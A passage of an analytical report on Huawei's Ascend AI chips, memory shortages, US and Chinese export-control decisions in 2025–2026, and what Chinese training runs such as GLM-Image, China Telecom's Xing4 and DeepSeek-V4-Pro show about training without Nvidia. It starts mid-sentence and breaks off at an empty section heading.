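Huawei's chip design and software had to work to train GLM-Image, whoever made the dies. But if the dies came from TSMC, the training run doesn't show whether SMIC can make enough good ones.

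### Kunpeng, Arm and the software

The Kunpeng processors that manage the accelerators use the Arm instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can carry out. Arm, a British company majority-owned by SoftBank of Japan, owns the instruction set, and Huawei designs its own processor cores under licence. Using Arm saves Huawei from persuading programmers to support a new instruction set, but leaves it dependent on a foreign company for future versions.

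Before the 2020 restrictions, TSMC made the Kunpeng 920, the version common in Huawei's A2 servers. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC also made the later Kunpeng 930, using a process more advanced than any available to SMIC. If so, Huawei's access to TSMC extended beyond accelerators.

The training software was more Chinese, since Huawei developed both MindSpore and CANN. But the code for running the finished model depends on PyTorch and libraries from Hugging Face, an American company. MindSpore's users also write their programs in Python, an international open-source language.

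It matters less that open-source software is foreign than that memory is, because a government can block future HBM shipments, while Chinese engineers already have PyTorch's source code and can keep using and changing it. Keeping up with outside developers' changes to PyTorch is harder, because Huawei has to adapt its own add-on each time.

### How many Ascend chips can Huawei make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from about 800,000 in 2025. Huawei expects the same total, according to the Wall Street Journal. The table breaks down the estimate by the source of the memory.

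| Chip | Number in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Earlier forecasts were much lower. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that Huawei planned about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across all its Ascend products. Each 910C uses two dies, so the number of finished chips would be lower than the number of dies.

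The estimates are closer than their totals make them look. Epoch AI and Patel's team both think Chinese HBM can support roughly a quarter of a million chips. The main difference is that Epoch AI adds the 950PR, which needs no HBM, and more leftover foreign stock. Epoch AI acknowledges that its smuggling numbers are very uncertain. The figure for Chinese HBM may also be too high, since *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. Without the 240,000 chips that rely on Chinese HBM, the total would fall to about 1.26 million.

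Memory limits output more than the factories for logic dies do, even though SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, is poor. In a simple model, yield depends on the area of the die A and the density of defects D:

Y = e^(−AD)

In an Epoch AI example, 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, only 18 per cent of the 910C's dies would work, because each covers about 665 square millimetres. Patel and colleagues say Ascend production needs at most 20,000 of SMIC's advanced wafers a month, out of a capacity they expected to reach 60,000 in 2026. A wafer holds about 80 of the 910C's dies. Even if only 18 per cent worked, 20,000 wafers a month would provide 3.4 million good dies a year, enough for 1.7 million 910Cs before packaging losses, though there would be far too little HBM for that many.

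Low yield still makes each chip more expensive, and slow production makes it harder to respond to demand. SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware.

The shortage has raised prices. Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan (about $36,000) for a 950DT, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E, a recent type, costs about $4,000 there, up from several hundred dollars a year before. At that price, the four stacks in the smaller version of the 950DT would cost $16,000, nearly half the accelerator's price.

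Chip counts also overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI counts the 1.5 million Ascends as equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the computing power it expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its share could stay near 1 per cent through 2028.

### What the newer chips change

The Ascend 950 makes Huawei less dependent on TSMC, because SMIC manufactures the chip's logic dies on a newer process, N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) predicted that N+3's yields would be too low for large AI chips. Huawei seems to have reduced the problem by using smaller dies, of about 400 square millimetres. In the yield model above, 35 per cent of these would work, twice the share for the 910C's dies. More of them also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce about 3.3 times as many working dies.

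The design also makes it easier to adapt software written for Nvidia chips. The 950 can run code as many small threads, much as Nvidia's chips do, so programmers need to do less of the manual tiling that earlier Ascends required.

Only some of the new chips are well suited to training. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for the first stage of inference, when a model processes its prompt. Its memory transfers 1.6 terabytes a second, half the 910C's rate. The 950DT, due by the end of 2026, reaches 4 terabytes a second and is the better chip for training, but it needs HBM, which is scarce.

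Huawei calls the memory in the two chips HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0 and presents both as its own technology, but it hasn't said who makes them. Tom's Hardware names CXMT as a partner, and Epoch AI suspects that HiBL is closer to ordinary low-power memory than to HBM. According to TrendForce, CXMT has begun making HBM3E on a small scale and plans to expand in 2027. That expansion could also be late, since Wccftech reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that mass production of HBM3, the previous type, had been delayed repeatedly.

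In September 2025, Huawei scheduled the Ascend 960 for the end of 2027 and the 970 for the end of 2028 (TrendForce, 2025). A year later it moved one version, the 960DT, up to the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026). Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same SMIC process as the 950, so most of its extra speed would have to come from more silicon in each package. Huawei doesn't plan to stack logic dies vertically in an Ascend chip until 2030.

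The earlier date may increase Huawei's need for foreign memory. Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, and has asked some to find the memory themselves, according to The Information. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei is also developing a custom HBM with twice as many data connections as the current HBM4 standard. Huawei will present it at a conference in February 2027. To replace the Korean memory with this design, Huawei will need a Chinese factory that can make millions of units.

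## Why did the chips matter to Beijing, Washington and investors?

Zhipu released GLM-Image on 14 January 2026. A day earlier, the US government had opened the way for Nvidia to sell its H200 accelerator to China, and Chinese officials had told technology companies to avoid buying it. Both governments were deciding how far Chinese AI developers should depend on Nvidia, and Zhipu said it had built GLM-Image without any Nvidia chips.

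### American controls before the release

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker chips to comply, but officials in both countries argued over those too. In 2025 President Trump banned and then allowed sales of one such chip, the H20. Chinese officials effectively blocked it from about August, according to Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero.

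Washington also tried to discourage people from using Huawei's chips. On 13 May 2025 the export-control agency, BIS, named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10* and warned that anyone using them without permission risked fines, imprisonment or the loss of export privileges. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably needed American licences to have the chips designed and made, and hadn't obtained them.

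BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke its rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025). It soon removed that phrase from its press release but kept the guidance. On 21 May, China's commerce ministry threatened legal action against companies that complied with the guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025).

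Zhipu's servers probably contain 910Bs, so BIS could regard the training of GLM-Image as a likely violation. The threat of enforcement mattered little to Zhipu, a Beijing company already on the Entity List. It mattered more to foreign companies that might have bought Ascend chips and could lose their American suppliers.

### The H200 decision

The H200 was Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip and about six times as fast as the H20. Beijing and Washington made their decisions about it within weeks of each other.

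| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the H200 | |
| 7 January 2026 | | News breaks that officials have asked companies to pause H200 orders |
| 13 January | BIS issues the rule allowing sales | Officials summon companies and tell them to buy only if necessary |
| 14 January | | Reuters reports that customs agents have orders to keep the H200 out; Zhipu releases GLM-Image |
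| 15 January | The rule takes effect | |

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau would consider each application individually instead of presuming to refuse it. The change applied to chips with less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 or H200 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The fastest 910B scores about 6,400.

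Exporters had to prove that sales to China wouldn't delay American orders or exceed half the number of chips they had shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test each shipment. Nvidia would send the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, as saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

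The easier review didn't help Zhipu, which was on the Entity List, because it didn't cover sales that other rules prohibited. Chinese buyers also had to stop prohibited companies from using the chips remotely. GLM-Image is therefore weak evidence of what a Chinese developer would choose if it could freely buy H200s.

Other companies' orders are better evidence. Reuters' sources said Chinese firms had ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's inventory, at about $27,000 each, for a total of $54 billion. Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to buy more than 200,000, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* (2026).

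Chinese officials gave no reasons for holding these orders back. The Decoder, citing The Information, attributed the pause to concern for the domestic chip industry. One Reuters source described the instructions as "basically a ban for now", but Reuters reported that it was unclear whether Beijing wanted an outright ban, was still considering restrictions or was looking for leverage in talks with Washington.

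The ban, if it was one, didn't last. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At January's price, that sum would buy about 89,000 H200s, less than 5 per cent of the original orders. Nvidia stopped the shipments in November without explaining why.

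### What Beijing wants, and how it pursues it

The Chinese government wants Chinese companies to be able to develop and run AI even if the United States cuts off their supplies. Its most flexible tool is informal guidance to buyers, which is easy to relax because there is no published ban to repeal. Officials told companies in January to buy the H200 only when "necessary" and deliberately left the word vague, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). They suggested exceptions for cases such as university research. In *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*, Nusca (2026) relays The Information's view that a formal requirement to buy Chinese chips might follow.

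The government has more direct control over what it pays for. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. The same month, the Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. The discount offsets the higher power use of Chinese chips, which need more electricity for the same work. To support chipmakers, the central government set up the third phase of its national semiconductor fund in 2024, with 344 billion yuan.

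Beijing has also encouraged companies to replace American software frameworks with Chinese ones such as MindSpore, according to tech360.tv. A company that buys Ascend chips but writes its programs in PyTorch can go back to Nvidia fairly easily. Moving its programs to MindSpore would tie it more closely to Huawei. This push has been one of the less successful parts of the programme so far, and tech360.tv reports that data from open-source platforms still show limited use of MindSpore.

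### How the companies and the press used GLM-Image

GLM-Image suited the programme unusually well because a private company outside Huawei had adopted both Huawei's chips and its framework. The MindSpore team made the connection in the title of its announcement by using the phrase "independently innovated" (*zizhu chuangxin*), an official slogan of China's technology policy since the 2000s. Zhipu was more restrained and presented its work as a useful reference for other developers.

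Tech360.tv drew a political conclusion from the model, that developers can build powerful multimodal systems without American semiconductors. Trivium China's *Zhipu debuts image model trained fully on Huawei chips* (2026), a note from a Chinese-policy consultancy, treats the combination of Huawei's chips and framework as the notable part of the release. Invezz reported the news alongside the H200 rule, which Washington had issued hours earlier.

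The timing made GLM-Image a convenient example for anyone who thought China could do without the H200. There is no evidence that the government arranged the timing. Zhipu must have chosen its hardware well before 13 January, although it could have picked the release date later.

### The share price

Zhipu's shares had been trading for less than a week. Invezz reports that the price had risen more than 80 per cent since the listing on 8 January, which would put it above HK$209 if measured from the offer price of HK$116.20. The gain had built up over several days of trading, most of them before GLM-Image was announced, although some coverage made it look like a reaction to the model.

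Invezz attributes the rise to general enthusiasm for Chinese AI and domestic chips and gives no separate figure for the day of the release. The enthusiasm extended beyond Huawei's partners. Shares in MiniMax, a rival AI developer, doubled in price on their first day of trading in Hong Kong, 9 January.

An analyst could estimate GLM-Image's effect on Zhipu's share price by comparing the closing prices on 13, 14 and 15 January and subtracting the average movement of similar shares. This might not separate the model's effect from that of the H200 news, which also changed the prospects of companies that rely on Chinese chips. Zhipu's shares also hadn't traded long enough to establish how much they normally moved in a day.

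### The November rule on remote use

Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia's best chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, without importing them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that such rentals could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

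On 16 November the US government moved to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing controls through third countries. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Members of Congress had been pressing for tighter rules, and the House had already passed a bill on remote access.

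The rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Connected data centres can count as one. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, regardless of the final customer, unless the buyer is American.

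Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could repeat the estimated pre-training of GLM-Image's generator in about a day and a half, but would need about 14 months to repeat that of Huawei's much larger Pangu Ultra. The limit would therefore hardly slow a developer making a model like GLM-Image, but it is a serious obstacle to training a large language model.

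The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders and is generally steering them towards much older manufacturing processes, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Huawei had already lost legal access to TSMC, so this mainly affects its Chinese competitors.

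China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures.

### What Chinese companies said it would cost

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that the next version of his company's Hunyuan model would take longer to train. His colleague James Mitchell expected no effect on Tencent's cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and can run them on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Ganglani (2026) reports both remarks in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*.

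Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that cloud revenue growth could slow from 53 per cent in the latest quarter to between 30 and 45 per cent before recovering by 2028. He also said the company might reduce its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

Smaller developers may lose more. Moonshot expects the time between its major model releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship language model, GLM-5.5, in November, but a source in the same article said the new rule could delay it until 2027.

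### Did the controls create a substitute, or do they still bind?

Many critics argue that the controls forced Chinese companies to build a replacement for Nvidia. Huang made the commercial case in April 2026, saying that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Lau expects the latest rule to "speed up" China's chip industry, and several analysts told the Associated Press much the same.

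Zhipu's history fits this argument imperfectly. It helped train GLM-130B on Nvidia chips in 2022 and trained GLM-Image on Ascend after the US added it to the Entity List. But it had helped train CodeGeeX on Ascend more than two years before the listing.

The controls of October 2022 can't have started the effort either, since researchers had trained PanGu-α on Huawei's chips by 2021. But the controls did give Huawei more customers. Beijing also gave it more customers by discouraging purchases of the H20 and H200 while Washington was willing to sell them. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). If he was right, looser controls wouldn't have stopped China from building a substitute, because its government wanted one anyway.

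The companies' 2027 spending plans support the critics better than GLM-Image does. Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips and may now move up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, AsiaOne's sources said. Alibaba and ByteDance are also redirecting money, partly to chips they designed themselves. The plans also show that these companies still wanted a lot of Nvidia hardware in late 2026, after years of export controls and official encouragement to buy Chinese chips.

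James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, disagrees with the critics. He told the Associated Press that Chinese AI firms still depend heavily on Nvidia's most advanced chips. AsiaOne's sources say domestic factories can't meet demand, and some expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. If Chinese chips could fully replace Nvidia's, the companies could buy them instead.

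Zhipu's delay is weaker evidence for this view than it seems, because one source blamed it partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's better defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Most forecasts of delays also come from anonymous sources or from executives who may want to lower investors' expectations.

Chai's side still has the better evidence about the present. The orders for two million H200s and Lau's admission about Hunyuan both suggest that Chinese companies can't yet get enough good chips for training. GLM-Image doesn't count against this, because it needed little computing power. As tech360.tv's source pointed out in January, Ascend was still unproven for Zhipu's much larger flagship models.

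The critics may still be right about the longer term. Wu says Alibaba's current chips can train even "ultra-large-scale" models, but he doesn't expect production to increase substantially until 2027 or 2028.

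## What does it show about training the largest models without Nvidia?

GLM-Image shows that Huawei's system could complete one fairly small training job. The largest language models need hundreds or thousands of times as much computation, and their developers have to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Several Chinese companies attempted runs closer to that size later in 2026. Those runs are better evidence than GLM-Image about whether China can do without Nvidia, though most of the companies published few details.

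### How small was GLM-Image's training?

Zhipu hasn't said how many tokens it used for the generator, so any total depends on a guess. One trillion is a round number somewhat above what Tencent used to pre-train X-Omni. At six operations per parameter per token, it gives

6 × (9 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 5.4 × 10²² operations

A common yardstick for the largest training runs is 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Training the generator would have taken about one two-thousandth of that.

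Developers can make very good models with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Zhipu's GLM-5 was the top-ranked open-weight model when it came out in February 2026. It uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token, and Zhipu pre-trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face. Only the active parameters add to the computation, so pre-training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 7 per cent of 10²⁶, but 127 times the estimate for GLM-Image's generator.

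The table converts these totals into chip-days, the work one chip does in a day. It assumes an Ascend 910B with a peak speed of 376 teraflops and a utilisation of 30 per cent.

| Run | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ | 910B chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, 0.3 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²² | 1/6,170 | 1,700 |
| Generator, 1 trillion tokens | 5.4 × 10²² | 1/1,850 | 5,500 |
| Generator, 10 trillion tokens | 5.4 × 10²³ | 1/185 | 55,000 |
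| GLM-5, pre-training | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 1/15 | 700,000 |
| Yardstick | 10²⁶ | 1 | 10 million |

A thousand 910Bs would finish the trillion-token run in five and a half days. Ten trillion tokens would take them eight weeks, but at about a thousand tokens per picture, Zhipu would have needed ten billion pictures. Utilisation makes less difference than the number of tokens. Teams training large models on Ascend have reported utilisation from about 12 to 50 per cent. The trillion-token run would take 14,000 chip-days at the lowest rate and 3,300 at the highest.

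Training the decoder may have taken more computation than training the generator. The decoder processes 4,096 patches for each 1,024-pixel picture, so training it on a billion such pictures would take 1.7 × 10²³ operations. Training GLM-4-9B-0414, the language model inside the generator, could have taken more than both. If Zhipu trained it on ten trillion tokens, that would have taken 5.4 × 10²³ operations, and Zhipu hasn't named the chips it used. Most of the computation behind GLM-Image may therefore have happened before the training that Zhipu advertised.

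Larger runs are also harder to manage. The 144 gigabytes needed to train the generator fit in one Atlas server, but GLM-5 would need about 12 terabytes, enough to fill 23 servers before counting intermediate results. Chip failures also become routine. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 chips has a failure about every five hours, and a cluster of 50,000 has one every 53 minutes.

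### The larger runs of 2026

The table lists the main cases after GLM-Image. "Active" means the parameters a model uses for each token.

| Model | Developer of the run | Parameters | Chips | Stage on Chinese chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, Huawei and others | 1.6 trillion | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training only | Long technical report |
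| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 1.6 trillion | 50,000, supplier unnamed | Whole training | Company statements |
| Spark-X2.6 | iFlytek | 293 billion, 30 billion active | Unnamed | Unclear | Company statements |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 285 billion, 17 billion active | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Pre-training, reportedly the rest too | 32-page technical report, livestream |
| Seed-OSS series | ByteDance | Unclear | Unnamed | Pre-training | Company confirmation |

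LongCat-2.0 used the most chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, released the model's weights on 30 June and said it had used domestic hardware for both pre-training and inference. It didn't name the supplier (Shen, 2026, *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*), but it said it had used HCCL, Huawei's communication library for Ascend, to make training more stable, so the chips were almost certainly Ascends.

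Meituan described its hardware as "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, and a SuperPoD is Huawei's name for a group of chips with very fast links between them. One version contains 384 chips, so tens of thousands would contain millions. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, gives a far more believable figure of 50,000 cards.

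Meituan also claimed the country's first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, which is doubtful because China Telecom and Huawei had described a TeleChat3 model with 1.1 trillion parameters six months earlier. The size of Meituan's cluster is more impressive. If the cards were complete 910Cs running at 30 per cent utilisation, they could reach the yardstick of 10²⁶ operations in about 15 weeks. In theory, a Chinese company therefore already has enough domestic chips in one cluster for a training run of that size. But utilisation tends to fall as a cluster grows, and Huawei reported the 30 per cent figure for its own sparse Pangu model on about 6,000 chips.

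LongCat-2.0 appeared less than two weeks after Shen wrote that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. It changed that only if it is good enough to count as a top model. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but parameter count is a poor guide to ability.

The other two companies' claims offer less detail to examine. ByteDance's research division confirmed that it had pre-trained its open Seed-OSS language models on domestic chips, which Chi and Xu describe as experience for larger runs later. That confirmation does not cover ByteDance's main models. According to Zhang, iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said Spark-X2.6 had overcome an "efficiency bottleneck" in training models for long tasks on domestic chips. The only cluster iFlytek described has 10,000 cards and is used to run the finished model.

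Huawei said in September that developers had trained more than 40 models natively on Ascend and CANN, according to *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. By that count, training on Ascend is no longer unusual, but the figure doesn't show how many of the models were large.

### What China Telecom disclosed

China Telecom provided the most detail about a large pre-training run. *TeleChat to Xing4*, which its researchers wrote with others from Huawei and the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, explains how they fitted both the model and the software to the 910C. The chip is strong at matrix multiplication but weaker at vector operations and at moving data to and from memory.

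The team compared a 60-layer version of the model with one that had 45 wider layers. Every layer adds small vector operations and some scheduling, while wider layers put more of the work into large matrix multiplications. The team chose the 45-layer design because it trained about 10 per cent faster.

Next, the engineers changed how they divided the model among the chips. In pipeline parallelism, groups of chips hold different layers and pass their results along. Groups with the later layers wait at the start of each step for the first results to reach them. They also finish first, because the gradient calculation runs back from the last layer, so they wait again at the end. With p groups and m batches of data, the idle share is

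(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

so four groups and eight batches waste 3/11, or 27 per cent, of the time. China Telecom instead spread each layer's parameters over several chips in the same SuperPoD and gathered them just before use. Each SuperPoD, or group of chips within the fast network, could then work through the whole model without waiting for another group to finish its layers. Only the combined gradients had to cross the slower links between SuperPoDs.

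On a test cluster of 1,024 accelerators, this cut the time per training step from 36.4 seconds to 31.8. The paper's summary gives the gain in speed as 16.1 per cent, but those times work out at 14 per cent. Two further changes cut the step to 24.5 seconds. One removed a matrix calculation that several chips had been repeating, and the other freed memory earlier by finishing part of the attention calculation sooner.

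The most useful result for judging GLM-Image came from changing how the servers use their ordinary processors. These send instructions to the accelerators, but they also run background tasks that can delay those instructions. China Telecom's engineers reserved some processor cores for training and moved background work to others. Training sped up by only 1 to 2 per cent on 512 accelerators, but by 5 to 10 per cent on 8,192, because one late chip can hold up all the others that need its data. A company that had trained only on a small cluster might never have noticed the problem.

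*TeleChat to Xing4* doesn't give the number of training tokens or the model FLOPs utilisation, but utilisation can be roughly estimated from the step times. Each step processed 16 sequences of 262,144 tokens. At 24.5 seconds per step, each accelerator handled 167 tokens a second. With 17 billion active parameters, that comes to 17 teraflops, under 5 per cent of the peak speed of even one of the 910C's two dies.

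The true figure must be higher, because the six-operations rule leaves out attention, which takes a lot of computation in sequences this long. In the one layer for which the team lists timings, three attention routines took up 64 per cent of the forward calculation. Developers also usually do most of their pre-training on shorter sequences. If all 8,192 accelerators in the full cluster had worked at the tested speed, they would have processed about 118 billion tokens a day, or ten trillion in 12 weeks. Processing that many tokens would take about 10²⁴ operations, which is 19 times the estimate for GLM-Image's generator and 1 per cent of the yardstick.

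China Telecom's engineers made a more flattering comparison in a livestream in late November. They said they had started with 60 per cent of the performance of Nvidia hardware with the same nominal computing power, then raised training efficiency to 93 per cent, as 量子位 reports. The 93 per cent seems to be relative to the Nvidia hardware, not a share of the chips' own peak speed. Outsiders would need utilisation figures for both systems to check it.

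The engineers also said that the cluster was available more than 96 per cent of the time and that recovery from a fault took minutes instead of three hours. These claims are consistent with each other. With a failure about every five hours, a three-hour recovery would leave the cluster working only 64 per cent of the time, while a ten-minute recovery would raise that to 97 per cent. According to Chi and Xu, China Telecom broadcast the status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards live for three days. This is weaker evidence than an audit, but few developers let outsiders watch a training run.

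It is less certain that the company used Ascend for every stage. 量子位 says Xing4.1-Preview was trained on the 8,192 chips from start to finish. In the technical report, China Telecom makes that claim about a smaller, 29-billion-parameter model it released in September. For the 285-billion-parameter model, the report names the chips used in pre-training but not those used in post-training, though it describes the post-training software.

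The number of chips is also unclear, because *TeleChat to Xing4* doesn't define a "card" and some Ascend users count each die of a 910C as a separate accelerator. On paper, 8,192 complete 910Cs equal about 6,200 of Nvidia's H100s, but 8,192 dies equal only about 3,100.

The finished model did well on SuperCLUE, a Chinese set of benchmarks. In November it tied for third place in agent tasks with 96.2 points, only 0.4 behind the leader, so that test may have become too easy to separate the best models. It also came third in coding with 73.3 points, ten ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This result is more informative and suggests that China Telecom produced a useful model as well as a demonstration of the hardware.

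China Telecom is now training a trillion-parameter model on Ascend. Its engineers said in the livestream that at one point this model had a lower training loss than the 285-billion-parameter one but did worse in evaluations. They traced this to small differences between the numbers the model produced in training and in inference. The smaller model had worked despite differences of around one per cent, but for the larger one the engineers had to compare the training and inference systems layer by layer and reduce the gap to 8 × 10⁻⁸. Some data that had caused no problems before also made the larger model's training unstable.

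Nvidia users also run into problems that appear only at scale. But the engineers say nearly all the published experience is with Nvidia's CUDA software, so a team that moves to a Chinese framework has to work out every step again itself. GLM-Image did little to change that, because Zhipu and Huawei published few details.

### DeepSeek's experience

DeepSeek had much more trouble with Ascend. Chinese officials encouraged it to train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei's chips, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times in August 2025. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and couldn't complete a training run, even with a team of Huawei engineers at its office. It used Nvidia chips for training instead and kept Ascend for inference. Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese chips were unstable, with slow connections between chips and inferior software.

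This account comes from unnamed sources, but it is a serious objection to drawing broad conclusions from GLM-Image. Zhipu also had Huawei's help, and DeepSeek's case suggests that such help wasn't always enough. Yet only three months earlier, Huawei had reported training its own sparse model with 718 billion parameters. Both accounts can be true, since DeepSeek had built its methods around Nvidia hardware, while Huawei had searched thousands of possible designs for one that suited its chip. China Telecom later changed its model to suit the chip too. A developer that designs for Ascend from the start probably has a much better chance of success than one that moves an existing project to it.

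DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026 and relied on Chinese chips only for inference, according to Shen. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a research organisation, then led an outside group, including Huawei, that tried to train the model further. The group used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs and updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, according to a Shenzhen government post quoted in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

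*SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the researchers' methods. The team began with publicly available training code, which reached only 11.67 per cent utilisation. Communication between accelerators took 52 per cent of the measured time. Much of the rest went on routines that left the matrix units idle. In the slowest of these, the backward pass of DeepSeek's sparse attention, the vector units were calculating for less than a tenth of the time, while the chip moved small pieces of data.

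The team reduced the number of chips that shared each attention layer, because chips that share a layer must communicate constantly. It moved some of the training state to the servers' ordinary memory and fetched each piece shortly before use. An AI agent rewrote slow routines and tested each new version on the chips, which made the sparse-attention routine about 1.2 times faster. Merging chains of small operations brought larger speedups, up to 8.9 times for one part of the network. Together, the changes raised utilisation to 34.22 per cent, nearly three times the starting figure.

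That is a respectable result for such a complicated model, and it shows how far a straightforward port can fall short. But the job was much smaller than pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend would be. The team specialised the model in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, and raised its average score on four tests from 70.2 to 77.3 per cent. Its fine-tuning recipe for the smaller V4-Flash covered at most 231 million tokens in 220 steps, and GLM-5's pre-training covered more than 120,000 times as many. At 34 per cent utilisation, a thousand complete 910Cs would need about ten months to pre-train GLM-5.

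DeepSeek has continued to invest in running its models on Ascend. On 1 December it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve customers from Huawei's chips. Chi and Xu report that, with prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens, the first token of an answer typically arrived in 277 milliseconds and one Ascend card brought in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. That revenue gives a company a reason to use scarce chips for inference rather than training, because a card used for training brings in nothing until the new model is ready.

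### Too few chips

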